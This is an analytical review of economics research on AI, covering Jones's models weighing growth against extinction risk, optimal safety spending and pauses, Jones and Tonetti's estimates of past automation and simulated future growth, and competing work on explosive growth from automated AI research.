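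If δ is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones called his values of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Since such a small difference can change the answer from 40 years to none, the model cannot guide a decision without a much better estimate of the risk.

If γ is 2, explosive growth of 30% a year barely changes the results. The formula gives 5 years of use and a 95% chance of survival. With log utility, it gives 80 years and a 45% chance of survival, in return for consumption billions of times higher than today's. Few people would accept that risk, which is a good reason to doubt log utility for such extreme cases.

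People may also disagree because some are poorer than others. A poor person has more to gain from growth than a rich person, and so would rationally accept more extinction risk.

### Singularities and longer lives

In his second model, Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking instead of guessing the actual risk. Society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently, and if AI causes extinction, it does so immediately. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

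If γ is 2 or more, even a singularity is worth little risk. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, and when γ is at least 2, people are already close to it. With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would raise it to a discounted average of 6.5, while a singularity would raise it to 7 immediately. The gain from a singularity is therefore half a unit out of 7, which justifies a risk of about 7%.

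The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 1 or below, a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing.

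Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on utility does not limit their value. Halving the death rate gives people a third more years of life after discounting, which would compensate for a 25% risk of extinction even if consumption did not rise.

The answer for γ = 2 therefore depends mostly on medicine. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those figures are close to or above the limits for consumption gains alone, but far below the limits for longer lives. The comparison favors AI because it assumes that we cannot get the medical advances more safely, either by other means or by waiting until AI is less dangerous.

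Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If we hardly discount the future and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls to 3% with γ = 2. If AI does lengthen lives, the limit rises above 90%, because so many future people would benefit. The limit is this high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

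These high limits depend on adding up everyone's welfare, so that additional or longer lives can make up for the chance that everyone dies. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tested this by letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 52%, but it fell to 8% when harsimony made the planner strongly averse to gambling with the size of the population.

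### Future people and pauses

A forum post by Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, summarizes Jones's paper and extends its first model. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

v = g/(δ − n)

With δ at 1% and n at 0.5%, society should wait until v reaches 20 instead of 10 before stopping. If n is at least as high as δ, it should never stop. According to Houlden, Jones's second model can also separate people's impatience about their own lives from the rate at which a government discounts the welfare of future generations. We can then give future people nearly full weight without assuming that individuals are perfectly patient.

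AI is also less attractive if the economy can grow without it. Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off, but economies would presumably keep growing. When Houlden adds 2% growth, the best running time for γ close to 1 falls from 37 years to 15, with g and δ as in Jones's example.

Houlden then asks whether society should pause before using the AI. He supposes that growth with AI is 30% a year, and that six months of safety work would reduce the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the safety work achieves the larger reduction. In his other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

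He also calculated the best length for a pause if the risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results suggested that it was often best not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. It searched for the best pause only locally, so it could miss a long pause that was better than either a short one or none. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases, but the post still contains the original table, which overstates the case against pausing.

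### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He wrote the paper for a project on the economics of transformative AI that Korinek co-organized, and he thanks Korinek, Trammell and Houlden for comments.

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits that 4% may not have been the right amount. He had earlier estimated with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow that avoiding a 0.44% mortality rate would have been worth 28% of GDP.

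Estimates based on the value of life are similarly large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that comes to 5% or 6% of GDP a year.

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end they face a single extinction risk, which their spending has reduced. They should spend until the last dollar brings as much benefit through safety as it would through consumption. This gives

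s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP they spend on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

In the baseline scenario, the risk is 1% without any spending, and half of it is impossible to remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

| Scenario | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
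|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

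He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look much too high by the paper's own figures. In the baseline, each person spends about $134,000 over ten years to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. Jones appears to have mixed up units in this March 2025 draft. He measures spending against a decade of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the benefit of safety about tenfold.

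With consistent units, the same model gives zero spending in the baseline. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the risk over the next decade were 5%, the best amount to spend would be about 8% of GDP a year. Even modest concern for future generations would justify some spending at a risk of 1%. So the paper's general point may well hold, but only for people who think the risk is at least a few percent or who care about more than their own lives.

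How much spending would reduce the risk is no better known than the risk itself. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but he has no data on how much safety research reduces the chance of extinction. The Covid comparison does not help here, because people already knew that staying apart would slow the virus.

### Who could stop AI

Erdil and Besiroglu considered the difficulty of aligning AI, meaning getting it to do what people want, only as something that might slow growth. Unlike Jones, they did not weigh that growth against the risk of extinction, so their view that alignment problems are unlikely to prevent explosive growth is not reassuring about that risk. If companies deploy AI widely before solving the safety problems, the economy may grow quickly while the danger increases.

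Both of Jones's papers on AI risk assume that one planner decides for everyone. harsimony calls a collective decision about AI "a big if". In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones sets aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down. An AI company collects the profits from another year of progress but bears only a small part of the danger, so it would probably continue well past the point where v reaches g/δ. In the 2025 paper, Jones writes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research, but he does not model such a tax.

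## Weak links against feedback loops, 2026

Jones's papers on extinction risk take the growth rate under AI as given. In 2026 he returned to estimating it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, written with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti measured how much of past US growth came from automation, then used the results to simulate the future. They labeled their March 29 draft preliminary, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued a newer version on November 23.

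### How much past growth came from automation

The model in the March draft builds on the 2017 chapter by Aghion and colleagues, in which every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti add that machines and people improve at each task at their own pace, and that a firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person.

The moment of switching then adds nothing to productivity, because a firm switches exactly when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth is therefore

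b + s_K × d

where b is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources common to every task, s_K is capital's share of income, and d is how much faster machines improve than people.

In the US private business sector, productivity grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. To separate b from d, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate x, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises labor's measured productivity by x/(1−σ). With σ = 0.3 and x = 1.7%, this effect is 2.4% a year. Labor's measured productivity grew by only 2.3%, so b is about −0.1% and d is about 3.6 percentage points. These are an upper limit for b and a lower limit for d, provided that firms tend to automate the tasks where labor is expensive.

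The finding that people hardly improved is plausible because the official data already subtract the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, inverts matrices much better than one in 1950.

They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

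### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to go through the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it first listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in years such as 1957 and 1967. For private business, the average estimate rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

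In their draft of January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. The March draft shows how much depends on it:

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, points per year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost without new automation (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

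A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The main finding holds for a wide range of values of σ, but the measured advantage of machines over people almost disappears if ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to get standard errors. That would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but not whether they are correct.

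The value of σ has better support. Nordhaus found that estimates of the elasticity between labor and capital clustered around 1, but Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many studies that favors 0.3. They also note that computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share should fall in this way if σ is below 1. This is good evidence about past computers, but AI might behave differently if it takes over many tasks that computers could not do at all.

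### What infinitely good software would add

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP. In the model's production function, each task contributes a term that shrinks as more of the task gets done, and a smaller total means higher output. A task's share of that total equals its share of GDP. Infinite productivity removes the terms for the automated tasks, which leaves 1−s of the total, and output rises by the factor

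(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ = 0.5, infinitely good software would make the economy 2% richer, and with σ = 0.3 the gain would be below 1%.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. They take this to be half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP, so s = 1/3. Output then rises by 19% with σ = 0.3 (the March draft gives 18%) and by 50% with σ = 0.5, and it more than triples with σ = 0.75.

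But this calculation holds the amount of every other task constant, so the people who used to do the cognitive work now do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the number of workers there would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of a tenfold or a hundredfold rise in output differ for the same reason. Office workers would need time to become electricians or nurses, so the lower figure is more plausible at first and the higher one later.

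### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add Jones's idea production function, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating the economy automates research too. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

They run the model at two speeds. In the slower version, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the faster version the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry since 1987. Because past data cannot show whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, they try three assumptions about those tasks at each speed:

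| Tasks left to people in the long run | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Growth rises for at least 75 years, then falls toward 0.5% | Growth rises quickly, but eventually falls toward 0.5% |
| A share that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly toward 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
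| None | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

At the slower speed, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. All three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so during that time we could not tell from GDP statistics which one we were on.

At the faster speed, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The explosion still takes nearly 40 years from the simulation's 2020 start, and it would presumably come later if the break with the past began later.

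Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is approximately

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is how much they assume people improve each year, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

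The computer industry's automation rate of 4% gives a Φ of about 2. For private business, the full calculation gives 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year with 1% population growth. But 0.95 is so close to the threshold of 1 that an automation rate of 2% instead of 1.7% would produce an explosion. In the January draft, the calibration based on past automation gave a Φ above 1. Whether Φ exceeds 1 matters much less for the next few decades. Projected income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above it in the March version.

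Jones and Tonetti write that Trammell and Korinek, Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, and several others "highlight theoretical possibilities", whereas their own paper measures automation and its effects. But their results include the same possibility, since they conclude that the feedback loop eventually outweighs the weak links unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

### Feedback between fields of research

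A second 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, finds much faster growth. Davidson, the economist Basil Halperin, Houlden and Korinek define explosive growth as faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Their model is semi-endogenous, like Jones's, but it has many fields of research instead of one. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and they call these links an innovation network. The network creates a technological feedback loop in which, for example, better software helps engineers design chips and better chips speed up software research. An economic loop also forms because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

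Two fields that improve each other can keep accelerating even if neither could alone. Suppose each doubling of software quality allows enough extra research to produce another 0.7 doublings. Progress in software alone then fizzles out, as in the studies of AI software when r is below 1. Now suppose each doubling of software quality also produces 0.4 doublings of chip performance, and each doubling of chip performance produces 0.7 further doublings of chip performance and 0.4 of software quality. If both double, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 further doublings, and progress speeds up.

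Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

### What separates the two papers

Both papers assume that ideas get harder to find and that higher output pays for more research, and in both an explosion is possible if automation outpaces the bottlenecks. They differ mostly on how fast automation will go, because Jones and Tonetti use data on US industries over 30 to 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues use the recent progress of AI.

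In Jones and Tonetti's model, bottlenecks make acceleration slow because σ is only 0.3 for every task in the economy. For Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks are a complication that fast automation can overcome.

Another difference, which has received less attention, is that a single process automates both goods and research in Jones and Tonetti's model, so AI cannot transform its own research while most of the economy stays the same. Davidson and colleagues simulate that scenario, and AI companies are trying to bring it about. Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore better suited to studying how quickly nursing or construction will change than how quickly AI will improve.

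Even their fast version starts slowly by the standards of AI forecasts. If the automation rate stayed at 4% a year, machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks in about 17 years, though the rate rises over time. At 1.7%, they would need about 41 years.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects to this in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He found much of a talk by Jones sensible but thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. (The March draft has 9.6%, so the 13% apparently comes from a later version.) He also expects that most weak links after 2030 will not involve human labor. If he is right, growth would be limited by things like energy or factory capacity, which investment can expand, rather than by the slow improvement of people.

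In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also considers weak links the main reason economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do. He uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as his example and quotes the January draft, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Those figures describe a continuation of past automation. For people who expect AI to break with the past, the computer-industry version is a better comparison, and it leaves a much smaller gap between the forecasts.

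### Fast AI progress and slow GDP growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are closer to Jones and Tonetti. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is about double the usual rate and falls between Jones and Tonetti's two versions. Moll and Imas add that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

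The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

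METR's estimate supports the first step in Davidson and colleagues' argument, that AI can speed up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about GDP. Well-specified tasks are probably among the easiest to automate, and if σ is low, doing them better adds little to output while people still do the rest. To predict economic growth, we would also need to know how fast automation is spreading to other industries.

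### Jones's own forecast

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, Jones takes seriously both a future in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which it resembles earlier technologies. He expects something in between over the next 25 to 30 years.

For the first future, Jones cites the speed of AI progress. By METR's measure, AI in mid-2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 11 minutes. Two years later, it succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take 12 hours. The accounts of such a future that he cites include Davidson's 2021 report and the paper by Davidson and colleagues.

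The case for the second future is that US growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Jones thinks growth would probably have slowed without them, because ideas get harder to find, and that AI might likewise keep it at 2% for a few more decades. AI could therefore have large effects even if growth stays steady.

Jones thinks that weak links will delay the gains without preventing them. Over several decades, growth could exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all of the weak links. GDP also leaves out some of the benefits. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI might help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer. In Jones's earlier work, longer lives justified far more risk than higher consumption did.

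The same weak links may bring the dangers sooner. When every task is essential, damaging one can do great harm, and an attacker does not have to wait for AI to master the rest. Jones's example is an AI superhuman at software engineering, which somebody could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones considered only extinction, but attacks like these could do enormous damage without killing everyone.

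The mathematics is just as lopsided. If the productivity of tasks worth a share s of GDP changes by a factor m, and nobody moves between tasks, output changes by the factor

[1 − s + s × m^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.3, making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by 0.4%, while making them a tenth as productive lowers it by 39%. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that Jones and Tonetti put the immediate loss at 68%. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti may have lowered σ in a later version. With σ = 0.5, the loss is only 8%. These are short-run losses, because an economy would move workers and machines to the damaged tasks as fast as it could.

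Jones now works for Anthropic, whose prospects depend on the answers to these questions. According to the journal's author note, he had finished the article and it was already in proofs when Anthropic contacted him about a possible job. He has been a paid employee there since June 30, 2026, on leave from Stanford and the NBER. The NBER version of his paper with Tonetti came out almost five months after he started.
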